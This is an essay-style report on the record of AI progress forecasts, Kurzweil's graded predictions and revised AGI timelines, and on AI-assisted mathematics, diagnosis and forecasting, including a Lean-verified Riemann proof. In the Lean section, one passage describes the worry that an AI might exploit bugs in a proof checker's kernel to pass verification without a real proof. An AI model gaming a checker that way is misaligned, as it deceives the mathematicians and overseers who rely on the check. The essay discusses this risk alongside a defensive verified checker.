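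The study also distinguished known work from new insight. People can estimate fairly well how long known work will take. Video games, for example, often come out late, but rarely by an absurd amount. People can't predict when a new idea will come, and mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture, such as the then unproved Riemann hypothesis. A forecast that AI will arrive when computers match the brain's speed assumes that only known work remains, so the forecaster has to show that no important idea is missing. The supercomputer Moravec predicted arrived on time, but the ideas that made language models possible came more than a decade later.

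Armstrong and Sotala advised breaking the problem into parts and publishing predictions that could be checked along the way. Kurzweil had already done more of this than almost anyone.

### Four scores for the same predictions

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009 in enough detail for people to grade it. Their grades differ greatly.

| Grader | Predictions counted | Correct |
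|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Volunteers on the website Youtopia | 171 | 30% |

Kurzweil published his second self-assessment in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Armstrong organised the volunteers and reported the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). The nine volunteers made 531 judgements on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 46% of the predictions false or weakly false, and the Youtopia group rated 57% that way. In both groups, slightly more than a tenth of the verdicts were "cannot decide".

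Armstrong set out the rules in a companion piece to *Assessing Kurzweil*, and some of them favoured Kurzweil. Predictions for 2009 had until 2011 to come true, and a trivial prediction counted as much as a daring one. But vague predictions got no benefit of the doubt. Volunteers had to decide what a reader in 1999 would have understood by words such as "many" or "routinely", and whether that reader could have profited from believing the prediction.

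Kurzweil read his own words more generously. IEEE Spectrum gives several examples:

- He had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and said they were. A market survey from 2008 expected them to reach only about a quarter of the memory market by 2015, and 6% of the market for other chips.
- He had predicted eyeglasses that project images into the wearer's eyes. Some existed, and he pointed out that he had never said they would be common.
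- He had predicted that people would commonly use translation software on the phone. He defended this by citing apps that appeared at the end of 2009.

Kurzweil scored his own predictions much higher than nine volunteers did, and wording explains more of the gap than timing does. Of the 102 predictions he first counted as successes, 13 were only "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a few years. Without them, his score falls from 94% to 82%, which is still about twice the volunteers' score.

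Kurzweil's score also depends on how his predictions are divided and counted. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would remain mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil half the credit for a forecast whose interesting part failed. In other places, splitting lowers his score, because a single wrong assumption makes several dependent statements false.

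The volunteers' scores are the fairer test of whether Kurzweil's readers learned anything reliable about 2009, since a reader in 1999 couldn't ask him what he meant. They are less useful as a measure of his talent for prediction. Armstrong thought that even 30% correct was far better than chance, but nobody knows what score chance would give. It would help to know how many of the same predictions a well-informed engineer would have believed in 1999.

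In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers, who graded 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. This time they judged only about a quarter true or weakly true and half simply false. His predictions about virtual reality did especially badly. For example, everyone who graded the claim that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images rejected it. His software predictions have done better, and several that failed, including phone translation, were merely early. His overall percentage is therefore a poor guide to the 2029 prediction, which is about software, but it is more worrying for the parts of the 2045 prediction that need machines inside the human body.

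The programmer Dan Luu reviewed futurists' records and found that poor predictors seldom examine their past errors seriously, and instead use a few successes to sell their next predictions. Kurzweil at least published dated predictions and graded them, though too leniently to learn much from his mistakes.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasters, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting political events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months usually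 took six to 18 months.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
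| Year in which AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most people on both tests, but he still greatly underestimated it. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030. He had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The researchers' median forecast turned out to be off by 28 years, and this was clear less than two years after they gave it.

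He attributes his errors to two mistakes. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Second, he misinterpreted percentage scores. These scores grow exponentially at first, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, and a test on which AI scores almost nothing may be only a few steps from being easy.

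A forecaster who underestimated the trend after 2024 would be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue for that one reason, so these misses offer fewer separate lessons than they seem to. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

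Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group who did much better on tests. The 421 participants, most of them fairly junior people working in AI, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, they predicted 88% and the result was 80.9%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. They underestimated revenue by almost half even though they were unusually ready to believe in rapid progress, with half of them expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

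A small collection of bolder predictions shows the opposite pattern. In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five prominent forecasts with settled outcomes. Only the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four failures included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's claim that AI would be writing 90% of code.

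These five forecasts were chosen because they were prominent, so they can't outweigh Todd's evidence, but they are fairly consistent with it. Claude was writing 80% of the code that Anthropic merged by May 2026, so Amodei's forecast for his own company was about a year too early, as Todd's rule for company leaders would suggest. Musk made a different kind of prediction, that an AI would be better than any person at everything, and a rapid rise in test scores doesn't show how far away that is.

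### What AI researchers have expected

Surveys of AI researchers are the usual alternative to asking a few famous people. The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2022, researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, that date was 2047, 13 years earlier.

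The wording of the question affected the answers even more than the year in which it was asked. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every human *occupation*, and the date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. The gap therefore suggests that many respondents had no settled view and were influenced by the wording.

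Each survey respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities. To produce a headline date, analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps call for judgement.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more careful definition of AGI. A system qualifies if it beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because these dates assume agreement before 2100, they are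 earlier than the dates when the overall chance reaches 50%. On the experts' figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%.

The panel predicted the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours. Before the three-week survey closed, METR had published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, close to the experts' forecast.

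### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has published its revisions more openly than most forecasters. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the arrival of superhuman AI in *AI 2027* in the year they considered most likely. Their median dates, with even chances of earlier and later arrival, were somewhat later. Readers who took 2027 as a firm prediction misunderstood the scenario, although its title made that an easy mistake.

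In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, more data had raised the estimate to about 75%. Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, according to Todd.

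The group's median dates moved too. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. The term means an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By April, his median was mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence.

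Three months later they changed their minds sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, make two forecasts, both on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development by much:

- A "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would do better using it alone than employing the world's best human researchers without AI.
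- There is a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Their main reason was METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic, from which they estimate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

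They then made new estimates in several ways. Extending recent trends in straight lines or exponentials gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. The runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure gave a median of February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data behind them comes from one company over a short period. If METR's estimate is too high, most of the dates will be too early.

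The surprise should also have made the forecasters less sure of themselves. Their model gave the observation less than a 4% chance, which is good evidence that something in the model is wrong, and they say they could not establish what. Selecting the runs that fit the observation keeps the model's other assumptions, including those that determine its later predictions. They were right to move their dates earlier, but the same failure is a reason to spread the probability more widely, towards later years as well as earlier ones.

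### What a good short-run record shows

In the survey of 421 forecasters, those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 did slightly worse on the 2025 questions than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance. Someone who has predicted AI test scores well for two years deserves to be believed about next year's scores, but the survey gives a reason not to extend that trust to the person's date for a singularity.

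Two people can forecast the same rise in AI test scores and disagree about what it would mean. One may think that an AI which can answer every question on a mathematics test is close to doing a mathematician's job, while the other may think the job consists largely of things no test measures. If scores rise as they both predicted, that won't settle which of them is right.

A prediction is useful for deciding between two views when the two sides disagree about it beforehand. Suppose an observer gives even odds to a singularity by 2045 and to steady progress without one. If a score of 94% on FrontierMath this year was equally likely under both views, the odds are still even after it happens. But if an event had a 40% chance under the first view and a 4% chance under the second, its occurrence would shift the odds to 10 to 1 in favor of a singularity.

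AI's effect on the speed of its own research is the best candidate so far for evidence of a singularity of Good's kind, because such a singularity requires AI to speed up that research and steady progress doesn't. The forecasters who took an intelligence explosion most seriously now infer that a speedup has occurred, but they had given it a very low chance of coming so soon. They therefore can't count it as a successful prediction, although it favours their general view over their critics'.

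Short-run forecasts also provide the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing. Todd could correct his two mistakes within months, and says his forecasts improved afterwards. Forecasters can't practise on singularities in this way. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises a similar problem for AI systems that forecast, asking how their success on ordinary questions declines as questions become less familiar. Human forecasters face the same problem, and a long run of good fits isn't enough to solve it, since von Foerster's population formula worked for thirty years before it failed.

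The errors that Todd found count against dismissing early dates on the grounds that AI forecasts are always too optimistic, since most of the recent ones were too cautious. The errors don't show that long-range dates are too late by a similar factor, because progress could be faster than forecast for two years and then be slowed by a shortage of chips.

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 will be the first open prediction to come due, but its definition will make it hard to grade, because no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to find out whether it would do better with the AI alone. An outside group would have to give people and machines the same research problems and compare the results. If human researchers are still clearly needed at the end of 2027, the forecast will have been too early, but Vinge's prediction will have three more years to run and Kurzweil's singularity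 eighteen. If they aren't needed, observers can then check whether each generation of machines takes less time than the last to produce a better one.

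## How far machine intelligence reduces uncertainty

People who predict a singularity expect the future to become harder to foresee, while people who predict machine oracles expect machines to make the world more predictable. Both can be right. A machine could reduce uncertainty about a specific question, such as whether a conjecture is true or which disease a patient has. The future could still become harder to foresee, because it would depend on what the machines discover next and what people do with the discoveries.

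The proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which a machine helped produce, helped settle a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, but it also left mathematicians less sure what their field would look like in a year. Within a day of the announcement, they had excellent reason to believe the hypothesis was true. Yet hardly anyone had foreseen the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the mathematician Terence Tao had said in October that the problem was beyond current AI and that people and machines might make further progress around 2050.

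Answering questions can increase total uncertainty, as a rough calculation shows. A machine that answers ten yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to go either way, removes ten bits of uncertainty. If those answers make twenty new projects possible, and each is as likely to go ahead as not, they add twenty bits of uncertainty about the future. Vinge's horizon concerns this uncertainty about the future, so better answers don't refute it.

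People could ask the machine about the future too, but it would have to predict what other machines will do. A strong chess program is almost certain to beat a person, but against an equally strong program it will score half the points on average, however good both are. A machine's advantage as a forecaster therefore shrinks as machines like it become more common.

### Proofs that anyone can check

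The Riemann hypothesis states that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which limits how unevenly the primes can be spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and didn't simply type in a request. Alpöge published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a mathematical argument, instead of an ordinary paper. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

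No referee could read it all, but the volunteers who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the result the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
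3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, which different people had written in different languages, accepted the proof.

One of those programs checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

People can check the proof, unlike an oracle's word, so they can accept the theorem without trusting Claude or Alpöge.

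They do have to trust the checkers. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that approves each step, and in other checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the worry that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has never seen one try without being told to. He built a checker, ready just in time for the Riemann hypothesis, that comes with a mathematical proof, assuming standard set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem.

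A larger risk is that the code proves something other than what people think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. If the mistake had instead made the statement too easy to prove, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

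On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45% came with Lean code. Of 290 theorems with code, Xena found around 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. On 4 December, OpenAI posted six papers about four-dimensional spheres. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted one counterexample. One is enough to refute the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the check didn't cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many.

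OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error broke an argument in one paper, and the other two relied on a construction from that paper. None of the three had Lean code. Three out of 722 is a very low rate, but it counts only the errors found on the first day. Until mathematicians work through the other manuscripts that lack Lean code, readers who rely on them are trusting the AI to be right.

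A correct answer can also leave people knowing less than they thought they knew. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a result the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. Researchers had assumed that the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables, and many had used this assumption, or a stronger version of it, to argue that other problems are hard too. The stronger version implied that no program could compare two long strings of text much faster than the standard method does. That comparison may still be slow, but researchers have lost their best reason for thinking so. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had the opposite effect, because every theorem that depended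 on assuming the hypothesis is now proven without that assumption.

### Answers without explanations

Even with an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, "we don't even know why the theorem is true", says the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). Written out as text, the proof would fill about 60,000 pages. Alpöge first gave the length as 250,000 pages but later admitted that was a joke, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

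In a 2019 essay, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain called this situation "intellectual debt", the gap between learning that something works and learning why. Such gaps aren't new, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain. Zittrain worried that machine learning would produce many more unexplained answers, that one system would use another's unexplained output, and that people would lose interest in finding the explanations because they already had the answers they needed.

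Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that mathematicians have begun to use Lean proofs as time stamps, to claim a theorem before they write it up in a form that people can follow. Earlier in 2026 an AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the full Riemann hypothesis, and human experts have since explained the argument, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports. Tao wants the profession to give more credit for explaining proofs and less for being first.

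The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. They are right that mathematicians want more than to know whether a result is true, but "empty" goes too far. The proof removed the risk that number theorists were still taking last year when they relied on an unproven hypothesis.

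Debt of this kind doesn't make a mathematical result less reliable, since a valid proof stays valid whether or not anyone understands it, but in medicine it can be dangerous. Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how a program that had learned from hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have withheld the care that improved their survival. The researchers caught the problem because they could read the rules that a simpler program had learned from the same data, whereas the accuracy figures alone would have given them no reason to look for it.

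### Diagnosis

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which doctors and an AI system, MAI-DxO, worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests one step at a time before making a diagnosis, as a doctor does with a patient. This is harder and more realistic than picking a diagnosis from a complete description. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts who propose diagnoses and argue about them (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*).

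| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The main figures come from Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The 22% figure and the count of 304 hard cases appear in a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

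The large gap on the hard cases overstates what a hospital would gain. The doctors were generalists, and in practice such patients go to specialists or to a team, whom Microsoft didn't test. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, makes this point and adds that much of the improvement came from the underlying language models. If so, newer models should do better still. The emergency cases are the fairer comparison because generalists do see patients like these, and in these cases the machine still cut the error rate from 53% to 20%.

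Published hard cases also have confirmed diagnoses, usually of diseases that clinics seldom see. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a test for it is right 95% of the time for sick and healthy patients alike. Out of 100,000 patients, the test will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so a patient who tests positive has less than a 2% chance of having the disease. A system's skill at recognising rare diseases therefore reduces uncertainty only if it also takes into account how seldom they occur.

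A program like Lean cannot check a diagnosis. A doctor can confirm some diagnoses with a biopsy or by watching how the patient responds to treatment, but that takes time, and some patients recover before anyone finds out what they had. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study compared answers with known diagnoses and did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The emergency cases came from a database of the same hospital's records, so a trial elsewhere would better test whether the results carry over.

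### World events

Forecasters can check their predictions about elections, wars and prices against what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a contest that asks about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers. In October 2025 the institute reported that the best language model was slightly behind superforecasters, scoring 0.101 to their 0.081 (lower is better) after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. A forecaster who is 91% sure of every answer and right 91% of the time scores about 0.08, while one who is 89% sure and right 89% of the time scores about 0.10.

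Other contests that year had similar results. Professional forecasters beat the best bots in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in the second quarter of 2025, but that summer a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth in an open Metaculus contest with hundreds of human entrants. The institute projected from the pace of improvement that language models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The early part of that interval deserves at least as much attention as the late part, because most forecasts of AI progress in recent years have underestimated its speed.

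An AI that matched superforecasters would be valuable because it would make good forecasts easy to get, but the world still wouldn't be very predictable. Superforecasters are good mainly at questions that resolve within months. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified them, found that the accuracy of expert political predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead. A machine could do better at that range by reading more or reasoning more carefully, but some of the difficulty would remain because it comes from the events themselves.

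### Small errors that grow

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer weather simulation with a number from an earlier printout, which showed 0.506 where the computer's memory had held 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while and then diverged from it completely. Systems that magnify small differences this way are chaotic, and they limit what any forecaster can predict, however intelligent.

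Suppose an error doubles every T days. A forecast that starts with an error e becomes useless when the error reaches a size L, which happens after

t = T × log₂(L/e)

If errors double every two days and the first measurements are 1,000 times more accurate than the forecast needs to be, the forecast lasts about 20 days. Instruments that are a million times more accurate add only about 40 more days. The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because errors in its smallest swirls grow fastest, and Lorenz later argued that no improvement in measurement would allow detailed forecasts much beyond a few weeks.

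Intelligence still helps within these limits. A better forecaster can build a more accurate model, choose where to measure, and predict averages that chaos does not affect, such as July being warmer than January. It can also try to change the outcome. The physicist Freeman Dyson summarized von Neumann's hopes for computers and the weather as a plan to predict stable processes and control unstable ones, where a small push at the right moment can have a large effect. A machine that did this would reduce uncertainty by acting on the world, and its owners would decide which farmers got rain.

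### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a traffic forecast affects what it predicts. Suppose a road has a 90% chance of a jam if nobody publishes a forecast. When a forecaster announces a probability p, some drivers stay away, and the real chance becomes 0.9 − 0.8p. If the forecaster announces 90%, the chance drops to 18%. Only an announcement of 50% matches the real chance, because 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The unpublished forecast of 90% leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether there will be a jam, while the accurate published forecast leaves 1 bit. Publishing the forecast therefore makes traffic on the road less predictable, although it may well also make the road less crowded.

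Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that an election forecaster can always find at least one figure that will come true after publication, as long as voters respond to it without sudden jumps. This answers part of Dubarle's worry about players who react to each result. Sudden jumps can make such a forecast impossible. If every driver avoids the road when the forecast is above 50% and takes it otherwise, no published forecast will be right.

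In some situations, more than one forecast would come true if published. If a trusted machine forecasts that a sound bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. The bank would have survived if the machine had forecast that instead, because depositors would have left their money there. Both forecasts would be accurate, so the forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between them. Whoever controls the machine therefore decides what happens to the bank, while appearing only to predict it.

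The sociologist Helga Nowotny argues in *In AI We Trust* (Nowotny, 2021) that people use AI to gain control over an uncertain future, but that, paradoxically, its power to make them act as it predicts "reduces our agency over the future". She blames this on people forgetting that an algorithm offers only probabilities. They treat a risk of disease as fate, for example, and adapt to it in advance. In her view, they are returning to the belief that the future is fixed, which the Enlightenment had taught people to give up.

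The paradox holds when people conform to a forecast, but many forecasts have the opposite effect. A flood warning lets a family leave in time, and someone who learns of a high risk of diabetes can change their diet and avoid it. People want these predictions to fail, and having them gives people more control over their lives. Nowotny's mistake about probabilities would still do harm here, since a patient who mistook the risk for a certainty might not change their diet.

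Nowotny also recalls the oracle bones of ancient China. Diviners held the shoulder blades of cattle over a fire and read a supplicant's future in the cracks. Elena Esposito, an Italian sociologist, examines the comparison with divination more closely in *Artificial Communication* (2022). Traditional statistics describes averages, such as how many drivers of a certain age will crash. Esposito finds that predictive algorithms, like diviners, give answers about a particular person on a particular occasion without giving causes. The major difference, in her view, is that diviners believed signs revealed an existing order, whereas an algorithm helps to produce the future it predicts, for example by selecting which advertisement a person will see.

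Her comparison with an oracle explains why an algorithm's prediction can feel like a personal message, though it is less personal than it feels. A program that puts someone's risk of a heart attack at 10% has compared them with similar people, of whom about one in ten had a heart attack. Anyone with enough of the program's past predictions can also count how many came true. That record is a better reason to trust or distrust the program than anything available to people who consulted oracles.

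Mihai Nadin, a scholar of computing and anticipation, distinguishes prediction, which extends patterns in past data, from anticipation, in which a possible future influences what a living thing does now. A tennis player, for example, starts to move before the opponent's racket meets the ball, because waiting to see where the ball goes would take too long. In *Machine Intelligence: A Chimera* (2019) and other work, Nadin argues that only living things can anticipate, because a machine's past state determines what it does.

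Nadin makes a good point that past data are a poor guide to something that has never happened, and that a machine that has learned only from them may miss it. But a chess program also chooses its present move by examining possible futures, and this seems to count as anticipation unless the definition requires life. Nadin might reply that chess has fixed rules, and Nowotny makes a similar point about the domains where AI has done best. Life has no fixed rules, but living forecasters don't cope with novelty very well either, as their date of 2035 for the Riemann proof shows. How much a machine reduces uncertainty depends on how often it is right, which people can measure without settling whether it anticipates.

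### Whose truth?

In *The Age of the Intelligent Machine* (2024), Alexander Amigud argues that nobody can build a superintelligence that makes sense of all human knowledge and identifies the best solution, because somebody has to decide which of its training texts to believe. Those texts contain truths, errors, fiction and propaganda. In Amigud's view, a model that takes sides gives "someone's version of truth", while a neutral one loses its standing as an expert and becomes an "interactive encyclopedia" that lists options for the user.

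Mathematics is the clearest exception. Amigud thinks machines have trouble with truth because they derive conclusions by manipulating symbols without regard to meaning, and he cites Gödel's and Turing's theorems on the limits of such methods. Those theorems show that some questions have no answer within a given system, but they apply equally to a human mathematician who uses the same axioms, and they didn't prevent a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Ignoring meaning is also what makes a Lean proof trustworthy, since the checker can't be swayed by reputation or wishful thinking. A little of the dilemma remains, because the Riemann proof depends on three standard axioms, as Sutherland confirmed. Some mathematicians reject one of them, the axiom of choice, though even they can agree that the theorem follows from the axioms.

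In diagnosis and forecasting, a model's answer can be neither neutral nor merely one party's view, because it can be tested against outcomes. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain takes a position, but anyone can compare a few hundred such forecasts with the weather that followed to find out whether the model is reliable. Any errors that its makers' opinions introduce will show up in the comparison. This works only where outcomes become known and people record them. A forecast about a war that might start in thirty years can't be checked in time, so it is closer to one party's view.

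Amigud gives the example of Google's Gemini model, which the company blocked from generating images in 2024 after it had drawn a pope as an Indian woman. He suggests that such pictures might show the world as it ought to be. But what past popes looked like is a matter of record, so a user who wanted to know got a wrong answer. Google had let a view about fair representation decide a question of fact.

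The dilemma is strongest for questions that no proof, outcome or record could settle, such as his example of whether God is dead, or how much a society should sacrifice for people not yet born. A model that answers such a question takes sides, and a million correct diagnoses would not make its answer more authoritative. But the alternative, not taking sides, is less humiliating than he suggests. Clients don't think of a good lawyer as only an encyclopedia, even though the lawyer lists their options, explains the drawbacks of each, points out which of their aims conflict, and leaves the choice to them.

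Practical questions often combine a question of fact with a question of value. A patient deciding whether to have a risky operation needs to know the chance of surviving it, which a machine may estimate better than any surgeon. The patient must also decide how much an extra year of life is worth if it begins with months in bed. If the machine replies only "have the operation", it has also made that second judgment for the patient, who may not notice.

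## Whether people come to depend on machine answers

A patient who asks a chatbot about a risky operation may follow its answer, forget it or get a second opinion. We can't tell which from the answer's accuracy, so testing the prediction that AI would become an oracle requires evidence about people as well as machines. The prediction also combines four things that can occur separately.

| | Meaning | What would show it |
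|---|---|---|
| Use | People ask the machine questions | Counts of users and of what they ask |
| Trust | People expect its answers to be right | What they tell pollsters, or how confident they are in an answer |
| Deference | People adopt its answer over their own | They accept a wrong answer when they would have been right alone |
| Dependence | People have lost the ability or the practical option to decide without it | They do worse when they lose the machine than they did before they had it |

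An editor may ask a chatbot for ten headlines and expect all of them to be bad. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may depend on a chatbot they don't trust, because they have nothing better.

### What people ask

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, said that by November 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT every week, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Fry also said that ChatGPT handled about a fifth as many search queries as Google, counting only the questions for which ChatGPT searched the web, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一*.

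Much of this use has little to do with oracles. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a digest from the United Nations University, classifies 49% of messages as "asking" for information or advice and 40% as "doing", such as drafting an email. Someone who gets a draft can edit it and need not believe anything it says. The most common topic in mid-2025 was "practical guidance", at 29%, but this category includes tutoring and how-to advice, so a request to explain fractions counts as much as a question about whether to leave a marriage.

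Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do. These made up about 6% of some 639,000 conversations, each with a different user, from March and April 2026. Health accounted for 27% of the guidance conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and money for 11%. In 22% of cases, people mentioned also turning to family, friends, professionals or other sources. The others may have done so without mentioning it, and a transcript can't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

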